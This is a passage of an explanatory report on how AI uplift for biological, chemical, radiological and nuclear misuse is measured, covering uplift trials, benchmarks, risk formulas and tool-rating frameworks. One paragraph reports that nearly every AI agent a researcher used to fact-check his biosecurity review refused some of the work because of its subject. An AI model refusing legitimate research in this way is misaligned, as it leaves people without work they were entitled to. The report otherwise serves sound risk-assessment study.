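It is easier to compare the two cases directly. Take the formula from Anterola and colleagues, with *N* for attempts a year, *P* for the chance of success and *H* for the harm per success. If the model changes only the chance of success, then

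$$\frac{R_{\text{with}}}{R_{\text{without}}} = \frac{N \times P_{\text{with}} \times H}{N \times P_{\text{without}} \times H} = \frac{P_{\text{with}}}{P_{\text{without}}}$$

*N* and *H* cancel, so an experiment on success rates could give the relative increase in risk even if nobody knows how many attacks to expect. This helps explain why uplift studies are common. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that companies use them for CBRN threats because reliable risk estimates are lacking. But a ratio doesn't give the absolute increase in risk. Tripling a risk of 1 expected death a year adds 2 deaths, while tripling a risk of 1,000 adds 2,000. The cancellation also fails if the model changes how many people attempt an attack.

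The result also depends on what the comparison group can use. Most studies compare a chatbot plus the internet with the internet alone. In 2026 the developer Reflection instead compared an early version of its Beam model with an existing model, Kimi K3, in a small planning exercise for novices. The result was not statistically significant, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), and Reflection used it as one input among several. This comparison makes sense for a single release, because people who can't get Beam could use Kimi K3. But if ten successive models each raise the risk 5 percent above the previous level, every release looks almost harmless while the total risk rises by 63 percent.

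### Walsh's calculation under other assumptions

Walsh's notional estimate is 500 expected deaths without a chatbot and 1,700 with one. Small changes in its assumptions change the estimate greatly.

The experts scored answers out of 10, with a 10 meaning that an answer included every key step. Walsh treated these scores as probabilities, so a 4 became 40 percent. For each group, a computer drew a score at random for each of the five stages, multiplied the five probabilities together, and repeated this 10,000 times.

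The average products, 0.005 and 0.017, are equivalent to scores of about 3.5 and 4.4 at every stage. Nobody knows how such scores relate to the chance that a plan would work. A plan with nine of its ten essential steps might be useless, or a competent person might supply the missing step without noticing. If the chance of success at each stage is the square of the score, so that a 5 means 25 percent instead of 50, expected deaths fall to about 2.5 and 29.

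Walsh also drew the five scores independently, which assumes that people who do well at one stage are no more likely to do well at the next. At the opposite extreme, anyone who completes one stage completes them all, and the overall chance of success equals the chance at a single stage.

| Assumption | Expected deaths without chatbot | With chatbot | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 500 | 1,700 | 1,200 | 3.4 |
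| Chance of success is the square of the score | 2.5 | 29 | 26 | 12 |
| Anyone who completes one stage completes all | 34,700 | 44,300 | 9,600 | 1.3 |

The same test scores are therefore compatible with 26 additional deaths or 9,600. Reporting the ratio instead doesn't solve the problem, because the ratio is largest where the difference is smallest.

Anterola and colleagues point out that multiplying a single probability for each stage also understates an attacker's chances if he can try another route after the first one fails. If a stage has two independent routes, each with a 10 percent chance of success, he has a 19 percent chance of completing it.

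All these figures describe written plans. When Walsh rated the stages for an unskilled person, again notionally, he judged planning to be the easiest. He concluded that AI's effects on the harder, practical stages may be more important to understand, but a written exercise tests only how people plan those stages. He also assumed that both groups' attacks would cause the same number of deaths, which he thought was the better assumption until someone shows otherwise. This simplifies the comparison, but a tool that improved a plan could also change how much harm it would do.

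### Early studies of written plans

The first two controlled studies date from early 2024 and tested models that are now several generations old. RAND, a US research organisation, asked 45 people with varying knowledge of biology and chatbots to plan a hypothetical attack. It randomly assigned their teams to use either the internet alone or the internet and a chatbot, and experts scored the plans. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reports that the teams with a chatbot did not score significantly higher.

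OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger experiment, which is the source of Walsh's scores. Half of the 100 participants were biologists with PhDs and half were undergraduates. They worked individually, all with internet access, and 50 also had GPT-4. OpenAI found "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, too small to be conclusive.

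Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that both organisations may have overstated their findings. RAND's report and press release concluded that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state group, but the study had tested only whether people could write a plan. A statistically non-significant result is also weak evidence that there is no effect, especially in a small study. The two results were not fully independent, since the same contractor, Gryphon Scientific, worked on both.

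Peppin and colleagues concluded from this literature that the language models of the time did not pose an immediate risk. That was a fair reading of the evidence in 2024, but we cannot assume the conclusion holds for the models of 2026.

### Uplift at the laboratory bench

Someone with a good plan still has to carry it out, and much of laboratory biology depends on tacit knowledge. A beginner who follows the instructions may not notice that a sample looks unhealthy, or may contaminate it without knowing.

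*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no laboratory experience attempted a common, harmless three-day procedure. Five could use the internet, and the other five could also use OpenAI's o1 model. Three of the five with the model finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If the model made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur by chance about one time in four.

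A second attempt added one success in each group. The paper gives final totals of four and three, but its own counts for the internet group add up to two. Experts also helped volunteers who got stuck, so neither total shows how many could have succeeded by themselves.

The researchers learned more from watching the volunteers. An earlier version of the chatbot, which could see and speak, repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. The version in the final study did not seem to have this problem, but people complained that its long answers slowed them down. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that studies like theirs should focus on how uplift happens rather than on statistical significance, because people and circumstances vary too much.

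A trial with many more people soon showed that statistical significance is still difficult to achieve. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 153 novices, mostly undergraduates. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and gave the other 76 the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and attempted five laboratory tasks without human guidance. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

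The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with the models (5.2 percent) and five of the 76 without them (6.6 percent) did so. The best estimate is that the models reduced the chance of success by about a fifth, but the 95 percent range runs from a reduction of three-quarters to an increase of more than two and a half times.

The participants with models did somewhat better on most tasks. In the easiest core task, growing cells, 69 percent of them succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. They also got further in 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. After the trial, the researchers pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

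Someone using Walsh's method might multiply together a factor of 1.4 for each of the three core tasks and predict that nearly three times as many people would complete them all. The trial found no such increase. Nine completions are too few to settle the matter, but they are a reason to be cautious about multiplying small improvements.

The trial was much less sensitive than its designers intended. They had expected 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish. In a separate survey, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted 12 and 27 percent. Because so few people in either group succeeded, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing). The Los Alamos researchers had recommended tasks that hardly anyone can complete without AI, so that any improvement would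 show. The larger trial suggests that a task can also be too hard, since a model's help doesn't show if nearly everyone fails even with it.

Active Site ran the trial, and its paper, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, reasonably concludes that the models probably did not have a large effect, though a bigger sample would be needed to measure it precisely.

Tacit knowledge, which is usually thought to keep novices out because text can't teach it, was a weaker barrier than expected in one of the trial's tasks, with or without AI. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult without a teacher. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone do a task teaches things that text leaves out. Automated laboratories could weaken the barrier further.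 Anterola and colleagues warn that such laboratories may turn some physical obstacles into informational ones, which a language model can more easily help with.

Other features of the trial could make its result understate or overstate the real risk. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40 percent of those with models never uploaded a picture to ask what had gone wrong. More determined users might have got more help from the models. But the researchers also supplied a fully equipped laboratory, simplified some tasks, and never required participants to combine the tasks into one continuous project.

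METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), a note by one of the trial's researchers, reports that the result led several people to lower their risk estimates somewhat. Lowering them was justified for the models of mid-2025. The result is weaker evidence about current models, which have helped pairs of generalist biologists design protocols as good as those of specialist teams.

### Larger gains on computer-based tasks

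Models of the same generation had a much clearer effect on work that people could do at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) studied 57 novices on eight sets of difficult biology problems, some with time limits of up to 13 hours. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, and each usually did one longer task, either with or without AI. The AI users had access to several models, including some that Hong and colleagues also provided.

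Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate than those without it. The figure is actually a ratio of odds. Adjusted accuracy rose from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, or by a factor of about 3.4:

$$\frac{0.05}{0.95} \times 4.16 \approx 0.22, \qquad \frac{0.22}{1.22} \approx 0.18$$

The odds ratio is close to the ratio of success rates when success is rare, but the two diverge as success becomes more common. If accuracy without AI had been 50 percent, the same odds ratio of 4.16 would have meant a rise to 81 percent, only 1.6 times as high. A company that multiplied the chance of success by 4.16 in a risk calculation would exaggerate even this study's result.

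The improvement is still large, and it appeared in seven of the eight sets. In the eighth, the researchers had given both groups the most useful scientific paper, so nobody had to search for it. This suggests that the models helped partly by finding information. On several sets, the models alone scored higher than novices using them, so users were not getting all the help the models could provide. Uplift could increase as people get better at using AI, even if the models stay the same.

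The 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* infers from these studies that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work. The comparison is rough because the participants and tasks differed, but the studies used some of the same models, so the contrast is unlikely to be due only to better AI in one study. An assessor should therefore not use a result from one kind of work to estimate success in the other.

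### What a knowledge benchmark measures

Human trials are slow and expensive, so developers rely heavily on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that test the model itself. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, asks about practical problems in virology experiments. The model has to pick all the correct statements from a list and none of the wrong ones, which makes the right answer hard to guess. In early 2025, according to METR, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of the virologists who took the test on questions in their own specialities.

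A score like this is good evidence that the model can recognise correct answers to difficult questions that experts have already put into technical language. Novices may not know what to ask, or whether to believe the answer. Hong and colleagues suggest this as one reason that models with excellent benchmark scores helped their participants so little. A benchmark also cannot measure whether anyone would follow the advice correctly. In addition, a model may score below its actual ability if the questions look like a test.

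Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia who worked for many years in biodefence, examined this gap in a review of several hundred papers. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026) covers what biosecurity evaluations measure and how far their results are from an estimate of real-world risk. For a language model, several steps lie between the two: the model has to know the answer, a user has to obtain it, the user has to act on it successfully, and the user has to intend harm. Benchmarks test only the first step, and the human studies test the second and part of the third.

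The leading models also score so well on many of the tests that the results can hardly distinguish them. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that all the publicly described benchmarks had rapidly saturated in this way, including those designed to capture practical laboratory skills. Companies also have private evaluations, but Epoch AI says outsiders know very little about the quality of most of them. Companies may keep these private partly to avoid spreading dangerous information, but the secrecy prevents anyone else from checking what the tests measure.

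A more recent RAND study, *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), found that some questions remain useful. It used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of each question together with the ability of each test-taker. Many tasks could no longer be used to compare recent models because all of those models answered them correctly. Recent gains were concentrated in hard tasks that, in theory, matter most for real risks.

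Models' scores are still rising. SecureBio, which develops biosecurity tests, tested a pre-release model on four sets of questions and found that it exceeded previous best scores. SecureBio remained concerned that the model could help experts with planning. The completed laboratory studies above can't confirm or dismiss that concern, because all their participants were novices.

### Whether to act on a proxy

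A proxy is a safe task that stands in for one too dangerous to test. Benchmarks and laboratory trials with harmless materials are both proxies. Companies have to decide how much to do based on the results.

The best argument for acting early is that trials are slow. The 153-person trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year to set up, and four new frontier models came out while it was under way. Companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. METR also points out that safeguards take months to build and refine, so a company that waits for a trial to show danger may not have them when it needs them. As a compromise, METR proposes running a large trial about every six months, which would help companies interpret benchmark results for models released in between.

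A low benchmark score is reasonable evidence of low uplift, because a model that knows much less than an expert is unlikely to give a novice expert help. Leading models now beat experts on most of these tests, so benchmarks provide much less reassurance than they used to. High scores are still not good evidence of danger, because a model can know a great deal and be of little practical use to a beginner.

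Peppin and colleagues argue against basing policy on assessments with weak methods. They want researchers to study the whole chain of events that leads to harm, including access to materials, skills and laboratories, because an attacker needs more than knowledge. Restrictions based on a misleading proxy can also hinder legitimate work. When Turner used a group of AI agents to check the facts in his review, nearly every model he tried refused some of the work because of its subject, and he eventually did the checking himself.

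The better choice depends on whether the company can reverse its decision. If it runs the model on its own computers, it can introduce a safeguard on weak evidence, then relax it after a reassuring trial or tighten it after a worrying one. It can't take back a model's weights once it has published them, so it has reason to demand stronger evidence of safety before publishing. Even for a model kept on the company's servers, METR considers a few months of elevated risk tolerable only if misuse is unlikely and the stakes are not too high.

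### The same model in four fields

Companies run similar tests for biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear threats, but a given score does not mean the same thing in each field. Amazon made an unusually direct comparison by testing one pre-release model in all four. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 527 non-experts, most of whom had taken at least one relevant college course. In each field, one group wrote hypothetical plans with only the internet, another used the model from the beginning, and a third wrote plans without the model and revised them with it the next day. Specialists scored the plans without knowing which had involved AI.

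The researchers defined material uplift in advance as a statistically significant improvement of at least 10 percent of the scale on at least one measure, for both new and revised plans.

| Field | AI-assisted plans with expert-level instruction | Met the test for material uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | No |
| Biological | 19% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | No |

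The quality of a model's answers is a poor measure of uplift, as the chemical and radiological results show. Experts rated the answers in the two fields almost equally, but the model improved on what people could do with the internet by enough to meet the criteria only in the radiological field. Amazon then changed the model's training and content filters, and Gupta and colleagues report that it no longer met the criteria in a repeat of the test.

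The table is not a ranking of the four dangers, because the nuclear exercise had a different goal from the others and nobody carried out any of the plans. Scarce materials also limit what a good nuclear plan can achieve, whereas Romero-Severson and colleagues say that a lack of skill is one of the main barriers in biology.

Suppose a model raises an attacker's chance of having a workable plan from 10 to 30 percent in two fields. The chance of getting the material is 1 in 10 in the first field and 1 in 10,000 in the second. The chance of having both then rises from 1 to 3 percent in the first field and from 0.001 to 0.003 percent in the second. The model triples the chance in both fields, but the absolute increase is a thousand times larger in the first. The ratio could also be smaller in the second field if anyone able to get such scarce material could also hire an expert and so would not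 need the model.

Chemistry and radiology fall in between, because their materials are in everyday civil use but do not multiply. An assessor who knows how tightly a country controls these materials can make a better guess at what a high score in either field means.

Secrecy makes scores on nuclear questions especially hard to interpret. A model trained on public text may score badly only because that text left out classified facts. A company's own staff may also lack the clearance to write realistic questions or recognise a correct answer. A low score on a test of public nuclear knowledge is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems, although scarce materials still offer protection. Biologists publish far more of what they know, so test questions in biology can be much closer to the real subject.

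### From capability scores to expected deaths

Few researchers have tried to convert test results into an estimate of harm. The most detailed attempt, Righetti's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), written for GovAI, covers one scenario, in which a person acting alone or a very small group deliberately starts an epidemic. Righetti multiplied estimates of how many people have the relevant background and resources, what share of them could do the work, what share would try, and what share of those the authorities would fail to stop. He then estimated the chance that an attempt would cause an epidemic and how many people would die.

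He asked what would happen if a trial showed that AI enabled an additional 10 percent of science and engineering graduates to do the necessary laboratory work and helped people write plans that experts judged satisfactory. He did not claim that any model had reached this level. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting events) reviewed the report and gave their own estimates.

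| Estimate | Righetti, before | Righetti, after | Reviewers, before | Reviewers, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual chance of such an epidemic | 0.15% | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 | 14,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 |

Righetti's central estimate of the added risk is thus 12,000 expected deaths a year if nobody introduces new safeguards. This is an average over rare epidemics, so most years would have no deaths from this cause and a few could have millions.

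The agreement between Righetti and his reviewers is encouraging, but they were responding to his report and his breakdown of the problem, so their estimates were not independent. The subject experts also differed from him more than the combined figures suggest. Their median estimates rose from 5,000 deaths a year to 7,000, an increase only one-sixth as large as his. The plausible ranges are also very wide, with Righetti's running from 146 to 35,000 deaths before the change and from 1,200 to 305,000 after it.

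The reviewers' estimates became more uncertain at each stage. Their range spanned about a factor of ten for the number of people able to do the work, a hundred for the chance of an epidemic, and a thousand for expected deaths. Righetti considers the evidence weakest on how many people would want to carry out such an attack and whether what they made would work, two questions that a better language-model benchmark would not help answer.

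*Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (2025) proposes giving a language model a single score, meant to resemble expected casualties per incident. The method divides an attack into four stages and uses casualty figures from incidents since 1975. These records give the calculation a factual basis, but most past biological attacks have been small. Their average toll gives almost no information about a deliberate epidemic, which has no precedent in the data and accounts for nearly all the deaths in Righetti's estimate.

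Righetti's method has the advantage of starting from a measurable quantity, the share of people who succeed at laboratory work. His threshold was a rise of 10 percentage points. In the 2025 trial, which used simplified tasks and a different group of people, completion was 1.4 points lower with AI than without it, so the trial gave no evidence that the models of that summer had reached the threshold. A company that instead used the 12-point improvement on Zhang and colleagues' computer-based problems would conclude that models of the same generation had already passed it.

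## Assessing models trained on biological data

A biological AI model's output is usually a sequence, a structure or a number, so many chatbot tests do not work on it. An assessor can ask a chatbot a virology question and mark the answer, but the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations* (2024) points out that sets of questions are no use for models that do not produce ordinary language. For these models, the assessor has to find out how often the predictions are right and what the designs would do, and the only direct way to test the most dangerous designs is to make them.

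### Predictions, specialist users and open release

Suppose a notional tool predicts which versions of a harmless enzyme will work better in washing powder. Only 1 in 1,000 candidates does. The tool picks out 90 percent of the good ones and wrongly picks 5 percent of the bad ones. From 1,000 candidates it selects about 51, and on average 0.9 of them work:

$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.05 \times 999} \approx 1.8\%$$

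The developer could truthfully call this tool 95 percent accurate, although 98 percent of the versions it recommends will fail. It is still useful because it cuts the number of tests a laboratory needs for each success from 1,000 to fewer than 60. But it helps only someone who can make and test 60 enzymes.

Most users of models trained on biological data are specialists, so a trial should compare skilled teams with and without the model rather than test novices. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that well-resourced groups may gain less in relative terms because they start from a higher level, but that even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms.

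Chatbot developers also test whether their models refuse dangerous requests. A model that works directly with DNA or protein sequences does not represent the user's intent, so it cannot refuse in the same way. Refusals may be a poor guide to risk even for language models that write sequences. According to the review, one benchmark found that a model's refusals poorly predicted how risky its protein sequences were.

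Many developers release their tools openly. In a set of 57 advanced tools, 82.5 percent had at least one open-source component. Assessors of an open tool can't count on the developer's controls to reduce the risk later. Halstead argues in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that biological tools may pose greater risks than chatbots and will probably need a distinct policy response.

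### What the US government asked in 2024

On October 4, 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asked the public how to assess "chem-bio" models, which it defined as models that can help analyse, predict or generate novel chemical or biological sequences, structures or functions. *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (2024) gives examples ranging from protein design tools to platforms that run experiments autonomously. Its questions cover five topics: assessing the models, reducing misuse, combining models, the models' effect on existing biodefence, and future research and cooperation.

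In two of its questions, NIST asked how developers could adapt benchmarks, automated tests and red-teaming from other kinds of AI, and how far one method could work for every type of chem-bio model. It gave people until December 3 to reply.

The Johns Hopkins center did not adopt NIST's combined category because its response covered only biological models. It also wanted NIST to remove "novel" from the definition, so that nobody would have to prove a design is new enough. It thought many models would need no safety measures and proposed examining a model for any of three reasons: the developer claims a worrying capability, the training data are highly sensitive, or the training used more than 10²³ computing operations. The computing limit is the easiest to check but probably the least reliable. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, notes that developers can build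 many of these tools with modest computing resources, and Johns Hopkins said the limit would need regular revision.

Johns Hopkins recommended reusing benchmarks that developers already run. Researchers have measured how changes to many proteins affect their function, and one public collection contains 217 sets of these measurements. Developers can show that a model is useful by comparing its predictions with them. Johns Hopkins proposed also treating the results for certain viral proteins as a safety test, because the same ability can often be used for both good and harm. It wanted the government to develop a standard set of these tests, starting with abilities that could contribute to a pandemic. Assessors would also use "review-based" methods, which do not involve testing a model's outputs, to decide which models to test.

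The Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), a non-profit partnership, was more doubtful about shared tests. Its *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (2024) explains that chem-bio models have no standard form of input or output. EBRC proposed a common framework from which assessors could build specific tests, and it expected methods for measuring uplift to apply more widely than other methods. It also warned that test scores did not correlate robustly with laboratory success. A detailed test for dangerous abilities could help someone seeking those abilities, so EBRC recommended restricting access to such tests and their results.

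Some of this disagreement comes from differences in scope. Johns Hopkins observed that the largest biological models of the time could all design proteins or genomes, so they had enough in common for a standard test. EBRC was also considering models of small molecules, for which a protein test would be meaningless. A shared method is therefore more plausible for a group of similar models than for the whole chem-bio category.

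Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) put more emphasis on policy. Its *RFI Response* (Batalis and Venkatram, 2024) described both the research opportunities and the concerns about biological threats. CSET's *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* directs readers to Batalis's toolkit, which describes the ways pathogens and toxins cause harm and what policymakers can do about them. An assessor who starts with the toolkit would ask which of these routes to harm is affected by the model before choosing a test.

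### What the institute's successor has done

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, according to NIST. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, the name it uses in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026).

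CAISI's work has included some biology. The contractor Signature Science announced that CAISI had selected it to help test both general-purpose and specialised chemical or biological models before release, and SecureBio (2026) mentions an earlier CAISI award for biological threat evaluations. But CAISI's most visible work concerns general-purpose AI. The Miami Herald's *US government to test AI models, expand oversight* reports agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, and CAISI has publicly evaluated general-purpose models including DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2.

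On November 24, 2026, the center published draft guidance on measuring uplift. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) (SI stands for super intelligence) is open for comment until February 22, 2027. If EBRC was right that uplift methods carry over between types of model, this guidance could help assess biological tools even if it was written mainly for chatbots.

### Published methods for rating concern

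Without established tests, assessors have relied on structured judgement. The National Academies' *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology* (2018) provides one framework, which Walsh recommends as a starting point for AI. It rates capabilities that synthetic biology, the engineering of organisms and their parts, makes possible. Assessors consider four categories, each with several components:

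- **Usability of the technology**, such as how easy it is to use.
- **Usability as a weapon**, or how well the result would serve someone who wanted to cause harm.
- **Requirements of actors**, such as the expertise they need.
- **Potential for mitigation**, or how far others could prevent or limit the harm.

The framework rates the level of concern for each capability relative to the others. Its categories include mitigation, so it covers some of the safeguards that Kaplan and Garrick distinguished from the hazard. None of the categories accounts for how many people would want to cause harm, so a high level of concern does not imply a high probability of attack.

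In 2024 Walsh proposed four steps to update the ratings for AI:

1. List the organisms of interest. These would include possible pandemic pathogens, likely candidates for misuse, and organisms that biotechnologists often engineer for good purposes, because AI tools for those probably already exist.
2. Search the literature and the web, and interview experts, to find AI tools that could help engineer the relevant traits. Some tools only predict a trait, but people could adapt them to design one.
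3. Judge how each tool affects the components of the four categories.
4. Revise the overall level of concern where the findings justify it.

Suppose a capability is rated medium because it needs rare expertise, and then a new tool makes the design work easy. One assessor raises the rating to high. Another thinks the laboratory tests are the real obstacle and leaves it at medium. Both have followed Walsh's steps correctly. Walsh acknowledged that the results would be relative and would not necessarily show whether total biological risk had changed.

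RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, rated particular tools. According to Zakaria, they defined eight categories, such as protein engineering and small biomolecule design, and found 1,131 tools from 76 countries. (The September 2026 review gives the total as 1,107.) They chose 57 of the most advanced tools and assessed each one's misuse-relevant capabilities, then its maturity and availability. From these they produced a composite score, which put each tool in one of three groups:

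| Rating | Tools | Share | Recommended response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 13 | 23% | Action recommended |
| Amber | 15 | 26% | Consider action, case by case |
| Remainder | 29 | 51% | No immediate action |

RAND selected the 57 tools because they were advanced, so the 23 percent rated Red is not a good estimate for the whole field. The 13 Red tools are only about 1 percent of all the tools found, but that figure is not a good estimate either, because RAND did not assess the other 1,074 in the same detail.

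The index's finding on access is more useful for policy. A tool's misuse-relevant capabilities did not correlate with how easy it was to obtain, and 61.5 percent of the tools of greatest concern were fully open-source. Developers apparently did not restrict the more worrying tools more than the others. A composite score can hide this kind of information, so a reviewer should ask for separate capability and availability ratings.

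The September 2026 review rates tasks instead of products. Its authors assign tiers to ten capabilities according to what someone could misuse, how accessible it is, and how serious the consequences could be:

| Tier | Capabilities | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High | 4 | Laboratory experiments run by AI agents |
| Moderate to high | 1 | Prediction of biosecurity risks |
| Moderate | 3 | Protein design |
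| Low | 2 | Data analysis |

For each capability, the review also names the main point for applying a safeguard, such as human authorisation for experiments run by agents and output screening for protein design. This makes the tiers more practical than a ranking alone, because a government can see whether to approach the developer, the laboratory or the DNA supplier. The review describes the tiers as a heuristic for coordinating governance, not a validated scoring system, and says that a capability's tier depends on context. Protein design is normally moderate, but its tier rises if the user can also order DNA, works inside a trusted institution, or has connected the tool to an autonomous system.

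### How far two assessors would agree

Assessors should agree most easily about facts they can look up, and least easily about what a hypothetical person could do with a tool.

| Method | Easier to agree on | Harder to agree on |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 framework | Which categories to consider | How much each category should count |
| Walsh's update | Which AI tools exist | Whether a tool removes the main obstacle |
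| RAND index | When a tool came out and whether it is open | How much its abilities would help misuse |
| 2026 capability tiers | Which task a tool performs | Which user and setting to assume |

An agreement rate can look better than it is, because two people will sometimes agree by luck. Suppose two assessors each sort tools at random in the same proportions as the RAND index. They would still choose the same group for about 38 percent of tools:

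$$0.51^2 + 0.26^2 + 0.23^2 \approx 0.38$$

If real assessors agreed on 70 percent of the tools, and chance alone would produce 38 percent agreement, their Cohen's kappa would be (0.70 − 0.38) ÷ (1 − 0.38), or about 0.52. This means they would have achieved only about half of the possible improvement over chance. A reviewer can ask an organisation to have two teams rate the same tools separately and report the kappa.

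Outsiders cannot easily check the RAND index because it does not disclose which tools reached the final assessment, as Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues point out in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*. Secrecy is reasonable here, since a public list of the most worrying tools would also help anyone looking to misuse them. Independent assessors could work from a confidential list instead.

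RAND is now building a continuously updated version, described in *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*. A public website will carry summaries, and only trusted government users will see the more detailed assessments. A language model will help screen new tools before experts review them. Developers will have a calculator that estimates a tool's risk from its characteristics and how they plan to release it. The same inputs will always give the same estimate, but two developers may describe the same model differently, and both have an interest in a low score. RAND says the calculator will not function as a safety certificate.

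### Counting the experiments a tool saves

Walsh also suggested a way to measure what a biological tool adds. Engineers of biological systems work in cycles of designing, building, testing and learning from the result. If an AI tool produces better designs, they need fewer cycles. For example, a team that needs 12 monthly cycles without the tool and 4 with it would save eight months. Assessors could make this comparison using harmless products, without asking experts to assign a level of concern.

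In 2024, Walsh found too little published evidence for a general estimate. Researchers usually compared AI with an older method after the same number of cycles, without continuing the older method to see how long it took to catch up. In one case he cites, machine learning gave a nearly 29-fold improvement over a traditional method, but the team had spent more than a year developing the machine-learning method. The version that performed best on the first task performed worst on a second, very similar one, where it was no better than the traditional method.

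Walsh thought a fair comparison might include that year of development. This is right for the team that built the method, but anyone who downloads a finished tool avoids most of the delay. For an open model, the assessor should count the time a new user needs to install, learn and adapt it.

Counting cycles also assumes, as Walsh's notional calculation did, that both methods eventually reach the same result. Walsh reasoned that enough rounds of ordinary engineering could in principle find any sequence an AI tool might propose, but the number of rounds needed may be impossibly large in practice. A small protein with 100 building blocks has nearly 190 trillion versions that differ from it in exactly five places, and a laboratory testing a million a day would need about 500,000 years to try them all. Researchers can narrow the search by keeping the best version from each round and improving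 it, but this can miss changes that help only in combination.

Later evidence on harmless proteins weakens the assumption that a tool only saves time. The 2026 review describes an AI-designed fluorescent protein that worked although it shared only 58 percent of its sequence with the closest known fluorescent protein. This falls far short of showing that AI could make the consequences of an attack worse, but assessors should no longer rely on the assumption.

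### The validation problem

A benchmark can show how well a model predicts known measurements, but someone has to build and test the model's new designs to learn whether they work. Such tests are routine for industrial enzymes, but if a model predicts that a design would be a highly dangerous pathogen, a successful test would create the danger being assessed.

Walsh argues that nobody should make and evaluate such an agent solely to find out how well an AI tool predicts, and he wants this restraint to become a norm. His main reason is that biological agents, unlike chemicals, can multiply and pass from person to person, so a small laboratory mistake could have very large consequences.

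The statistics support him, because an assessor would learn very little from one experiment. If a laboratory made 30 designs and all of them failed, the tool's true success rate could still be almost 10 percent, because a tool with a 10 percent success rate has about a 4 percent chance of failing 30 times in a row. To rule out a success rate above 1 percent with similar confidence, the laboratory would need about 300 failures. If each experiment had a notional 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an escape, 300 of them would have a combined chance of about 3 percent, which is a substantial risk to accept for improving one number in a calculation.

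If scientists refuse to run these experiments, governments may also restrict a useful model whose dangerous predictions are wrong, or ignore a model whose dangerous predictions are right. Walsh's norm would not forbid research done for another purpose, such as developing vaccines, and some evidence may come from that. But people disagree about which experiments could produce something dangerous. Walsh mentions a long dispute over when scientists can "reasonably anticipate" a result, and doubts that a new definition in US policy will necessarily end it.

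He suggests that assessors state the tool's capability as an explicit assumption. They could calculate the risk as if 1, 10 or 50 percent of the designs worked, and show which conclusions change. The capability would still be unmeasured, but readers would not mistake a guess for a measurement.

### Past measurements in chemistry and nuclear weapons

Chemists can check a model's toxicity predictions more easily. They can leave some compounds whose toxicity has already been measured out of its training data, then compare its predictions for those compounds with the measurements. Testing a new compound can still be dangerous and may be illegal, but the sample will not multiply if it escapes.

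The review describes a drug-discovery model that researchers repurposed to list tens of thousands of potentially toxic molecules. Because the list included some known agents, the predictions could be partly checked without making a new poison. This check did not show that the other molecules would be practical weapons. The Cambridge researcher Lalitha Sundaram notes that plenty of toxins were already well known and that the tool did not address matters such as stability.

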